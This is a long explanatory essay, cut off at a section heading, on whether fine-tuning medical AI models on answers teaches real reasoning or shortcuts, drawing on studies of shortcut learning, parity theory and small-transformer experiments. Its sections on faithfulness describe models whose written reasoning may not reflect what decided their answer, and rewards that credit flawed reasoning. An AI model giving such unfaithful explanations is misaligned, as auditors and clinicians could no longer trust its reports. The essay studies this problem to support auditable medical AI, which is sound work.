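# Whether fine-tuning on answers teaches reasoning or shortcuts, and what this means for auditable medical AI

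## What is fine-tuning on answers, and what would learning to reason be?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing AI model further to reproduce given outputs for given inputs. Developers commonly use it to adapt general-purpose models to medicine. They take a large language model, which works with text, or a vision-language model, which also takes in images, and train it on medical questions paired with correct answers. These models can score well on exam questions and on questions about scans, but researchers disagree about what the scores mean. A model may have learned to work from the findings to the diagnosis, or it may have learned cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. The difference matters to patients whose cases look different from the training data, and to anyone who later has to check why a model reached its conclusion.

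*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an exam question about a 3-year-old boy who arrives at an emergency department with a fever, a hoarse voice and a cough like a seal's bark. He makes a high-pitched noise when he breathes in and is struggling for air. What is a chest X-ray likely to show? The options are (A) increased interstitial markings, (B) consolidation in part of the lung, (C) the thumbprint sign on a side view, and (D) the steeple sign.

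The answer is D. The boy has croup, an infection that narrows the windpipe just below the vocal cords. The narrowed airway looks like a church steeple on a frontal X-ray. The thumbprint sign is a swollen epiglottis seen from the side, and it suggests epiglottitis, a different illness. The word "croup" appears nowhere in the question or the options, so someone who reasons through the case has to supply it.

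### Four ways to train on one question

The simplest target is the letter D. In *answer-only fine-tuning* the model receives the question, $x$, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights so that the correct answer, $y$, becomes more probable. The loss, which is the number that training drives down, is

$$-\log p(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives D a probability of 0.25, a blind guess among four options, the loss is 1.39. At 0.9, it is 0.11. The loss depends only on this probability, so a model that reaches 0.9 by identifying croup has the same loss as one that reaches it because "bark" and "steeple" often appear together.

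*Fine-tuning on written reasoning* puts reasoning steps, $r$, into the target before the answer: the cough and the noise suggest croup, croup narrows the airway below the vocal cords, the narrowing looks like a steeple, so D. The loss becomes

$$-\log p(r, y \mid x) = -\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

The first term on the right covers writing the given reasoning, and the second covers giving the answer after that reasoning. The loss is a sum over tokens (words or pieces of words), so if the reasoning takes 200 tokens and the answer takes one, 200 of the 201 terms in that sum concern the reasoning.

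*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), says that training on long reasoning of this kind compels a model to internalize real causal structure. The formula doesn't guarantee that. It is the same imitation loss with a longer target, and a model could lower it a good deal by learning how medical explanations usually sound. The longer target does train the model to produce explanations. *Med-V1* (2026) trains a pair of small models to check biomedical claims against source articles, using the reasoning as well as the verdict because a label alone would not directly supervise the explanation.

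*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning text written or verified by medical experts as the gold standard. Such text is expensive, so developers more often copy the reasoning of a stronger model, a practice called distillation.

In *reinforcement learning on answers*, the model writes its own response to the croup question instead of copying a given text, and a program checks only the final letter. Liu and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each question, eight in this study. Each response's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight end in D, the correct answer, those two score about +1.7 each and the other six about −0.6 each. The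 update then makes the text of the two more probable and the text of the six less probable. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The objective is to make the model's own responses end in the correct answer as often as possible. The reasoning earns credit only through the answer letter it leads to. For example, the response that Liu and colleagues print for the croup question diagnoses croup and picks the correct answer, D. But it wrongly describes the steeple sign as a finding on a side view, and the thumbprint sign as a rare finding in croup that is more typical of a narrowed trachea. Under the training rule, this response would still earn the full reward.

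*Process supervision* scores the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that do this scoring in medicine, each reasoning step is labelled plus or minus, and the scoring model's probability of a plus is the step's score. In the croup response, the step that diagnoses croup would get a plus and the remarks about the thumbprint sign a minus, even though the final answer is right. A trainer can then use these scores as rewards. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk, 2026) takes a related approach to questions about medical images, adding a reward for the reasoning path to the usual reward for an exactly matching answer.

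Step labels take a lot of work, since someone has to judge every step. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately left out the step labels in its data and trained a medical verifier with only one label for each whole chain of reasoning. This approach takes less labeling work, but a single label on the croup response would not show which sentence went wrong.

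### "Trained on answers" and "trained by imitation" are different properties

"Trained on answers" describes the labels, while "trained by imitation" describes how training uses them. People often confuse the two, which muddles much of the argument about medical fine-tuning. Answer-only fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answer labels, so it fits both descriptions. Fine-tuning on written reasoning is also imitation, but the model learns to reproduce the reasoning as well as the answer. Reinforcement learning on answers needs only the answer labels and involves no imitation.

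In *MedVLM-R1*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same small vision-language model in two ways, once with the imitation loss (SFT) and once with GRPO, on the same 600 question-answer pairs about MRI scans. They also used different prompts, asking the SFT model for a single letter and the GRPO model to think step by step before answering. The GRPO reward included a point for putting the thinking and the answer between the right markers. If the two models then behave differently, the cause could be the learning rule or the chance to write out reasoning before answering.

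Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train a "No-Thinking" model. It received no accuracy reward if it wrote anything outside the answer markers, so it learned to output only the letter. Its expected reward is then $p(y \mid x)$, the probability whose logarithm answer-only fine-tuning raises (leaving aside the terms that keep each update small). The two methods therefore have almost the same objective and differ mainly in how they optimize it. The imitation loss pushes hardest on questions where the model gives the correct answer a low probability, while a reward teaches nothing about a question until the model happens to give the right letter. So reinforcement learning need not involve any reasoning in writing, and in this case the variant without written reasoning was slightly more accurate on average than the one with it.

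### Four things people call reasoning

Whether training "teaches reasoning" depends on what "reasoning" means. The word has at least four meanings, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

One is *steps computed inside the network* before the model writes anything. For the croup question, that would mean the symptoms activate an internal representation of croup, which in turn makes "steeple sign" more probable. Researchers have to look inside the model and intervene to establish this, because neither a correct answer nor a written explanation is enough. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a sentence that needed the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California,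 it answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so a single answer can evidently involve both real steps and a memorized association.

The same researchers gave the model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen. The model proposed asking about visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, though the prompt never mentioned that condition. After the researchers suppressed the model's internal features for preeclampsia, its top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder and bile duct disease, the other diagnosis the model had represented. I'd call that close to ideal evidence for a single case, but such cases are selective. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave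 satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes.

The internal step is also sometimes missing. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes experiments in which models built a hidden representation of the linking fact when they combined two facts, but skipped it when a direct association was available. Removing the direct associations reduced performance by nearly a factor of three.

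A second meaning is *steps written out*. A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its answer. The evidence for this kind of reasoning is the text itself, so it is the easiest kind to observe and also the easiest to overrate. The MedVLM-R1 paper reports one response in which the model's entire written reasoning was a statement that it would now analyze the spine image. It then gave the correct letter.

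When people say that a model has learned something general, they usually mean *accuracy on unfamiliar cases*. A model may instead have learned a *shortcut*, a rule that gives correct answers on the training data but fails when an incidental regularity in the data changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those images: classify by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. The network learned to classify by position, so it did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes moved.

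New images with the same layout are *in-distribution*, meaning that they resemble the training data. Images with the shapes moved are *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they differ from it in a stated way. In-distribution tests can't separate the three rules, however many images they contain. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

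For the croup question, a suitable test would keep the feverish toddler and the noisy breathing but replace the barking cough with drooling and a muffled voice, which point to epiglottitis. The correct answer should then change to the thumbprint sign. A model that has only linked noisy breathing in toddlers to the steeple sign will still answer D. Passing this test rules out that shortcut but not every other one, which is why the definition includes the words "in a stated way". Liu and colleagues trained on two sets of medical exam questions and counted four other medical question sets as out-of-domain, while Pan, Liu and colleagues trained on MRI and tested on CT and X-ray. These changes are quite different, and success on one is little evidence of success on the other.

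Finally, by reasoning, clinicians tend to mean a *medically sound argument*. Ren and colleagues describe clinical reasoning as a cycle of proposing diagnoses that would explain the findings, working out what each one predicts, and weighing the accumulated evidence. For the boy, this means considering both croup and epiglottitis, knowing what each looks like on an X-ray, and noticing that the barking cough and hoarseness favor croup. The evidence for this kind of reasoning is a qualified person's judgment of each step against medical knowledge. That judgment needs some latitude because several valid arguments can support the same decision.

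A model can reach a correct answer through valid reasoning that uses little medical knowledge. When asked to identify the finding on an MRI scan, MedVLM-R1 ruled out stomach ulcer and liver cirrhosis because the image showed a spine. That left nerve compression and cord pathology. The model correctly chose cord pathology but gave no reason for preferring it.

### A sound explanation can still be an unfaithful one

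A radiologist who agrees with every line of a model's explanation has learned that the argument is sound, but not that the model used it. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgment of an explanation can only measure plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that also distinguishes describing how a model decided from giving the right argument for the task.

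An explanation can have either property without the other. The croup response contains false statements about X-ray signs. Perhaps the model believed them and used them to eliminate option C, in which case that part of the explanation is faithful but medically wrong. Or perhaps the model had already chosen D because of the barking cough, and the rest of the explanation played no part in its choice. The text looks the same either way. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure it by degree. That seems right to me for medicine too, where an explanation needs to be faithful enough for the use someone makes of it.

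A system is *auditable* if it leaves a record that lets another person check how and on what basis it reached a conclusion. Liu and colleagues suggest that visible reasoning steps offer a chance to audit a model's behavior. An auditor can use these steps to catch a false statement about the thumbprint sign, but the steps show what the answer was based on only if they are faithful.

### The claim under examination

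Two 2025 papers, MedVLM-R1 (Pan et al.) and Med-R1 (Lai et al.), blame supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the weak reasoning of medical vision-language models. MedVLM-R1 argues that relying too heavily on training on final answers often leads to overfitting, shortcuts and worse results on out-of-distribution data, and that such training "provides minimal incentive for cultivating reasoning abilities". Med-R1 makes the first point more strongly, saying that SFT "inherently biases models toward memorizing task-specific shortcuts".

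The complaint about shortcuts is a prediction about unfamiliar cases, and out-of-distribution tests can check it. "Inherently" is a strong word, though, because training data often fit several rules equally well, as the stars and moons show, and which rule a network learns depends on the data and the network as well as the loss. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which SFT, mostly on written reasoning, generalized under favorable conditions.

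The complaint about incentives is less clear. Neither the answer-only loss nor a reward for the correct letter gives credit for reasoning steps themselves. Under both objectives, steps help only to the extent that they make the right answer more likely. The remedy both groups propose, reinforcement learning, uses the same final-answer labels as the method they criticize, so the labels alone can't be the problem. If reinforcement learning does produce better reasoning, the cause must be something else that changed, such as the model learning from its own attempts or having space to write before answering.

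## Can answers alone teach a model the steps?

When several rules fit the same labels, as with the stars and moons, training determines which one the model learns. It changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the current loss, so the model tends to learn a cue early if it is easy to pick up and usually right. After that, learning a harder rule reduces the loss by less than it would have at the start.

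### A scanner mark that is right 95% of the time

In a hypothetical hospital, half the chest scans come from patients with a certain disease. One scanner prints a small mark in the corner of its images, and staff usually send sicker patients to that scanner. The mark appears on 95% of scans from patients with the disease and 5% of the others, so its presence or absence matches the diagnosis in 95% of all scans.

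A model that has learned nothing gives each diagnosis a probability of 0.5, and its average loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that uses the mark and nothing else does best by giving 0.95 to whichever diagnosis the mark suggests. Its loss is

$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.199$$

So the mark alone removes about 71% of the loss, with no medicine involved.

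Now suppose the disease also causes a shadow in the lung. The shadow gives the right diagnosis in 90% of scans, and its errors are independent of the mark's. A model that learned only the shadow would lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.325, a drop of 0.368. If the model already uses the mark, also learning the shadow lowers the loss from 0.199 to 0.119, a drop of 0.080. The pressure to learn the disease is therefore about a fifth as strong once the model uses the mark.

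Accuracy stays at 95% even if the model learns to use the shadow as well as the mark. When the two disagree, the mark is right about 68% of the time, so the model does best by always following the mark. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see no benefit from the model having learned any medicine.

At a second hospital, the mark appears at random. The model that uses only the mark gets 50% there and is confident in its wrong answers, so its average loss is 1.52, more than twice that of a blind guess. The model that learned both the mark and the shadow also gets 50%, because it still follows the mark whenever the two disagree.

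These results depend on the mark agreeing with the diagnosis in 95% of scans. If it agreed in only 80%, the shadow would be the better cue, and the model would follow the shadow when the two conflicted and score 90% at both hospitals. If the mark agreed in every scan, the model could reach zero loss using the mark alone, and training would not push it to learn anything about lungs.

### The COVID-19 X-ray models

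Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they relied on. These image classifiers output probabilities rather than text, but they learned from labels, as a model fine-tuned on answers does.

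The training data were close to the 100% case. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. DeGrave and his coauthors call this worst-case confounding, since a model can do well by recognizing which dataset an image belongs to.

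The models did well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models dropped just as much, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

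X-rays carry a small marker that shows which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the two sources. The researchers then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

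The models had not ignored the lungs entirely, since maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lung fields. But DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. Their estimate is rough but the reasoning is sound, because half the performance disappeared at the new hospitals and some of the remainder probably rested on cues that happened to carry over, such as patient positioning. A test at a new hospital can therefore miss a shortcut. For example, if one sex is more likely to test positive at both hospitals, a model that infers sex from the X-ray will seem accurate at both.

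DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent, but the cues they used were not unusual. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other documented cues, including the make of an MRI scanner, ink that surgeons draw on skin before photographing it, and chest drains. Models are especially likely to rely on drains because doctors insert them after finding the problem.

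Whether a shortcut is available depends on how people collected the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with models that each respond to one image property. If such a model can tell positive images from negative ones, that property is a usable shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast. The three collections curated by medical professionals had neither, but this doesn't rule out other shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues had taken positive images from the publishers of one of these three collections, paired them with negatives from another archive in the same region, and still got models that failed elsewhere.

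The strength of the cue matters too, as the scanner mark example suggests. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) varied how strongly an irrelevant attribute was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, and found that classifiers' reliance on the attribute depended on the strength of that correlation. In one dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex. The best remedy combined two methods. The first repeated under-represented combinations of attribute and diagnosis until the attribute no longer predicted the diagnosis. The second split the model's internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and another for the attribute, and penalized statistical dependence between them.

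In the scanner example, repeating the 5% of exceptions until they count as much as the other 95% makes the mark worthless, and the shadow is again worth its full 0.368. But this works only if someone already knows about the mark and the data contains some exceptions to repeat. Janizek told the Allen School that corrections of this kind fail when the association is perfect.

Shortcuts are also easy to overdiagnose. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it. It cites PathoROB, which tested 20 models on microscope images of tissue from 34 medical centers. Several models grouped the images more by center than by biology, but a model that encodes the center may still not use it for diagnosis. Establishing reliance requires changing the cue while keeping the clinical content the same and checking whether the answer changes,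 as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

### Parity: when a nearly correct rule earns nothing

A model can learn to rely on a scanner mark because a partly correct rule lowers the loss. Theorists have studied the opposite problem, in which a partly correct rule doesn't lower the loss, so training gets no signal pointing toward the full rule. Their standard example is parity, where the input is a string of bits and the answer is whether the number of 1s in a fixed but unknown subset of positions is odd or even.

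Suppose the input has eight bits and the hidden subset is positions 1, 3, 4 and 6. For the input 10110010, those positions hold 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is odd. A model that has found only positions 1, 3 and 4 and computes their parity is right whenever bit 6 is 0, which is half the time. A model that uses the irrelevant positions 2 and 5 is also right half the time, so finding three of the four positions gives no better accuracy than finding none.

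This holds for every wrong subset. Write the two bit values as +1 and −1, so that the parity of a subset is the product of its bits. For a true subset $S$ and a guess $T$, the average agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i\in S}x_i\prod_{i\in T}x_i\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i\in S\triangle T}x_i\Big]=0 \quad\text{whenever } S\neq T$$

Here $S\triangle T$ is the set of positions in exactly one of the two subsets. Positions in both cancel out because a bit times itself is 1, and each remaining bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. There are 70 subsets of four to try with 8 bits, and about 601 million subsets of sixteen with 32 bits.

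Kim and Suzuki (2024) explain in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that the gradient, which sets the direction of each update during training, is almost the same whichever subset is the true one. The differences shrink exponentially as the input gets longer, so tiny errors in the gradient can hide them.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, combine earlier results of this kind with a new positive one. Without labels for the intermediate steps, the error rate on parity stays close to 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of bits. With these labels, a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input one item at a time) can make the error as small as desired, using a number of updates that grows only polynomially.

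The steps form a tree. The network first learns the parity of the relevant bits two at a time, then combines the results in pairs until only the answer is left. For 32 bits with 16 relevant ones, that makes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 labels, each of which depends on just two earlier values. For the first label, the network has to find the right pair among 496. For the last, the earlier results are also inputs, but there are only 1,035 pairs. A wrong pair still doesn't improve the network's predictions, but searching a thousand pairs is feasible, much more so than searching 601 million subsets.

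During training, the network works from the correct results of all earlier steps, but in use it has only its own results, which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is still at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of the 15 steps fails 1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 15% of the time.

They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on parity. It was the same size as the language model BERT-base. It learned the 32-bit task easily when trained with the steps, but without them it had learned nothing about the task after more than 2 million updates.

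Their most general theorem extends beyond parity to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Each such function breaks down into a manageable number of simple logic gates, and a network can learn it efficiently if the training data include every gate's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these functions include some that no polynomial-time method can learn from answers alone.

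Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer learns parity even faster, in a single update, when training supplies the correct steps. Their model contains a fixed component that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so it only has to learn which positions to combine.

### How far the parity results reach

These theorems cover particular hard tasks and particular ways of learning. Parity is hard to learn from an averaged gradient, even though the answers contain enough information to solve it. Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden subset from roughly as many examples as there are bits. Wies and colleagues note that their negative result for parity applies to full gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset for each update. Others have shown that the more common stochastic version, which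 uses a few examples at a time, can learn parities from specially constructed starting weights.

Diagnosis is also much easier than parity to learn from answers, because a partial rule improves accuracy. For example, a model that looks only at fever can still predict infection better than chance. Training can therefore improve the model gradually, but the model may end up relying on the scanner mark.

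During pretraining, a general language model has probably read that a barking cough suggests croup and that croup produces the steeple sign. Fine-tuning on answers then only has to teach the model to combine these two facts, which is far easier than finding sixteen hidden positions. Wies and colleagues leave open which tasks need labels for the steps.

### When does a reward for the right answer favor the right steps?

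Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, take up this question for a model that already has the pieces. In their setting, the model has a fixed set of skills and writes out its reasoning by choosing one skill at each step. A checker looks only at the final result, as in reinforcement learning on answers. What decides the outcome is a quantity they call the task-advantage ratio:

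$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{correct result}\mid\text{the model chooses this skill at this step})}{P(\text{correct result}\mid\text{the model chooses another skill})}$$

On average, training makes the choice more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose the right skill has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ at every step and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. Then training finds the right sequence, and the number of updates it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which is manageable even for fairly long chains.

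Parity fails this test in practice. If the model starts by choosing at random, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$ for $d$ bits, or about one in 2 billion for 32 bits. In an easier task, where each mistake halves the chance of a correct result, the right skill has a ratio of at least 2 at every step, however long the chain is. Barzilai and colleagues think ordinary reasoning problems are more like this, because a wrong step usually makes a correct result less likely but a model can sometimes recover from it.

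The starting model matters as well, and they prove it with a very small example. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. Writing 1, 1 is always correct. Writing 2, 2 is correct only when the prompt is 1, and a mixed pair is always wrong. Let $p$ be the model's initial probability of writing a 1 at each step. If the first digit is a 1, the result is correct with probability $p$, since the next digit must also be a 1. If the first digit is a 2, the result is correct with probability $(1-p)/2$, since the next must be a 2 and the prompt must be a 1. So writing a 1 has the advantage only when

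$$p>\frac{1-p}{2},\quad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{1}{3}$$

With the same reward function, a model that starts above one third ends up always right, while one that starts below it learns to write 2, 2 and stays at 50%, even though it could represent the better solution.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented hospital, where a model can read either the mark, which is right 95% of the time, or the shadow, which is right 90% of the time. The ratio for the mark is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A reward for correct answers would therefore favor the mark, just as the imitation loss does, so changing the learning rule doesn't remove a shortcut that is in the labels.

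The theory simplifies a good deal by assuming that the skills never change during training and that the model learns only from its successes. Nobody has yet measured the ratio in a large language model, and Barzilai and colleagues call this an open question.

### A small model that learned hidden steps

Experiments with small models can show what answer-only training does when researchers control all the data. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) from scratch on short chains of arithmetic. A typical problem is "a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, what is c?" The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. The arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning results wrap around after 22, so that each number is a single token.

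The training problems had one to five steps, with 25,000 different patterns for each length from two to five. The researchers removed test problems whose opening calculations matched those of a training problem beyond the first step, so the model couldn't answer by recalling an intermediate result.

When the lines always came in the order of the calculation, the model reached 100% accuracy on new problems of up to five steps. It also got 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones right. It had never seen a problem of either length, so memorized answers would not explain these results.

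Lin and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the intermediate results inside the network. They ran the model on a problem and on a slightly altered copy, copied a piece of the internal state from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much support for the correct answer fell. The pieces that mattered were at the end of each line and in deeper layers for later lines, as one would expect if the model computed the lines in order.

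A further test checked what those pieces contained. For example, a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 makes d equal to 15, and so does the altered copy a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10. Copying the internal state from a run on such a copy had an effect in the first two lines but little from the third line on. When the alteration changed d, the effect continued past the second line. So the network was passing forward the value of d rather than the numbers that produced it.

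The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. Each line takes six tokens, so with a window of six the model couldn't access the previous line's result and could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly with a slightly wider window. Together, these tests are strong evidence that answer-only training had produced real intermediate steps.

### The same model with the lines shuffled

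Lin and colleagues then shuffled the lines of the training problems without changing the arithmetic. Accuracy stayed at 100% on two-step problems but fell to about 40% on five-step problems.

The errors had a pattern. Solving the problem a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b properly gives a = 8, b = 5 and c = 9. Ignoring the letters and adding the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, also gives 9. The order of the lines doesn't affect the sum, so this trick works on shuffled problems and doesn't require working out which line depends on which.

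If the middle line becomes b = 3 − a, then b is −5 and c is −1, which is 22 modulo 23, but the old sum still gives 9. A minus sign in front of a letter reverses the sign of every number that went into that letter, so a solver has to trace the letters, which the trick had avoided, to know which numbers those are.

The model's accuracy followed this closely. On five-step problems in calculation order, it scored 92% when no line subtracted a letter, 20% when one line did, and between 3% and 5% when two or more did, about the 4% expected from guessing randomly among 23 numbers. Its accuracy also barely depended on the order of the lines, which fits a model that adds up signed numbers. The accuracy of the model trained on ordered lines varied only slightly with the number of subtracted letters, even on seven-step problems.

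This shortcut fits its own training data less well than the scanner mark does. Each line after the first had a one-in-four chance of subtracting a letter, so only about 32% of five-step problems had no subtractions. The model therefore learned a rule that fails on most five-step problems, even though a better rule would have reduced the loss considerably. The better rule was evidently too hard to reach from there, which makes this case more like the parity problem than the scanner mark.

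The success with ordered lines is also limited, because the letter in each line of that data always comes from the line just before. The model never had to look for it, and a model that relies on this order would presumably fail if the lines were shuffled. Lin and colleagues therefore describe both models as relying on shortcuts, as their title says. That seems a little harsh on the first model, which learned real steps for ordered lines, computing each intermediate value and using it.

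They also tried more data, larger models and pretrained ones, and report that the problem persisted, but their figures are more encouraging than that suggests. On five-step problems where every possible line subtracted a letter, the original model scored at chance. A pretrained GPT-2 trained on far more patterns, including 500,000 for five-step problems, scored between 44% and 47%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more recent pretrained model, scored between 40% and 69%, depending on the order of the lines. The weakness shrank a lot but didn't disappear, which supports the point that pretrained models may already have some of the pieces.

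Large models from 2024 showed the same weakness when they had to answer immediately. On three-step problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted letters rose from zero to two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted letters than on three-step problems with two of them. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because nobody outside the companies knows what arithmetic these models trained on.

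### Facts have to appear in the right place

Medical questions depend more on facts than on arithmetic. For example, finding the drug that treats the infection a particular tick carries takes two lookups, first the infection and then the drug. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts and on two-step questions of this form, again with no written steps.

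The model learned in three stages. It first memorized its training data. Much later, it began to answer new two-step questions made from facts that had already appeared in other two-step questions. Later still, it could use a fact for the first lookup even if it had seen that fact only by itself.

The second lookup never became that flexible. The model could use a fact there only if it had seen that fact used as a second lookup during training, even if it knew the fact and used it correctly as a first lookup. In the medical example, a model could work out the infection from the tick, know which drug treats that infection, and still fail to name the drug. The third stage appeared when 80% of the facts featured in two-step questions, but not when 50% or 30% did.

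Ye and colleagues also found that the presence of an intermediate result inside the network is weak evidence that the network uses it. While the model was still only memorizing, they could read the linking fact from its internal state in 92% of cases for facts that featured in two-step questions, but the model couldn't yet answer new two-step questions. Its reasoning improved as its internal states for the same linking item became more similar across questions. Only an intervention could show whether the model relied on the information, as with the medical centers in the tissue images. When the researchers moved such a state from one question into another after the model had learned to generalize, the answer often changed to match the transplanted item.

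In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) compared answer-only training with training on written steps. For both, they trained the same 12-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The training data included individual facts about every entity, but its multi-step questions involved only 90% of the entities. The test questions used the remaining 10%.

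| Task | Answer-only, familiar entities | Answer-only, held-out entities | Written steps, held-out entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest or lowest of three | 100% | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three | 100% | 18% | 92% |
| Sort four | 100% | 4% | 83% |
| Follow a chain of two facts | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 100% | 0% | 1% |

(The sorting scores give credit for each correct position.)

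Training on answers alone was nearly enough for picking an extreme value, but the model scored 0% on following a chain. That score fits what Ye and colleagues found, because the held-out facts had never served as a second lookup. Writing out the steps solves this problem because once the model has written down the linking entity, the second lookup is an ordinary question about a single fact, which it can already answer.

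Models trained on written steps still failed the last task. They usually listed the candidates for each condition correctly but then failed to pick out the one the lists had in common. On the comparison and sorting tasks, although every training example included the correct steps, models went through a period in training when they often gave the right answer after a wrong written step. Their steps and answers became consistent only later.

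### What in the data decides the outcome

Training a model only on answers can teach it hidden steps or a shortcut, and the loss function doesn't determine which. Lin and colleagues got both results with the same architecture and arithmetic by changing the order of the lines. When the lines were in order, one simple procedure worked on every example. When they were shuffled, solving the problem required working out what depended on what before calculating anything, and the model instead learned to output a sum that was sometimes right.

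Medical data will often resemble the shuffled case. The decisive finding may be in the first sentence of a patient's history or the last line of a lab report, and its meaning can depend on something several paragraphs away. The data may also contain simple cues that usually predict the answer, and then the exceptions matter most. If every toddler with fever and noisy breathing in a training set has croup, a model can predict the diagnosis from those two signs without learning to use the barking cough. Adding toddlers with the same two signs who drool and have epiglottitis would make the cough useful for prediction, provided there are enough of them that relying on the two signs alone noticeably increases the training error.

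A dataset can contain every fact that a diagnosis needs and still lack questions that use those facts in the second step of reasoning. Pretraining may fill some of these gaps, so results from models trained from scratch may understate what fine-tuned medical models can do. Lin and colleagues' pretrained models still had the weakness, though in a milder form.

In-distribution scores don't show whether a model learned the steps or a shortcut. In Pengmei and colleagues' table, every model scored 100% on familiar entities, including those that scored zero on unfamiliar ones.

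## What does fine-tuning do to the reasoning a model writes out?

A model fine-tuned only on answers can usually still write out its reasoning when asked. A hospital might therefore want to train a model on plenty of cheap question-answer pairs and still get a chain of thought on request for the doctor to read. But the training changes the same weights that produce the chain of thought, and no example in the data contains one, so the written reasoning can get worse while the loss keeps falling.

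### Cutting, blanking and rewording the steps

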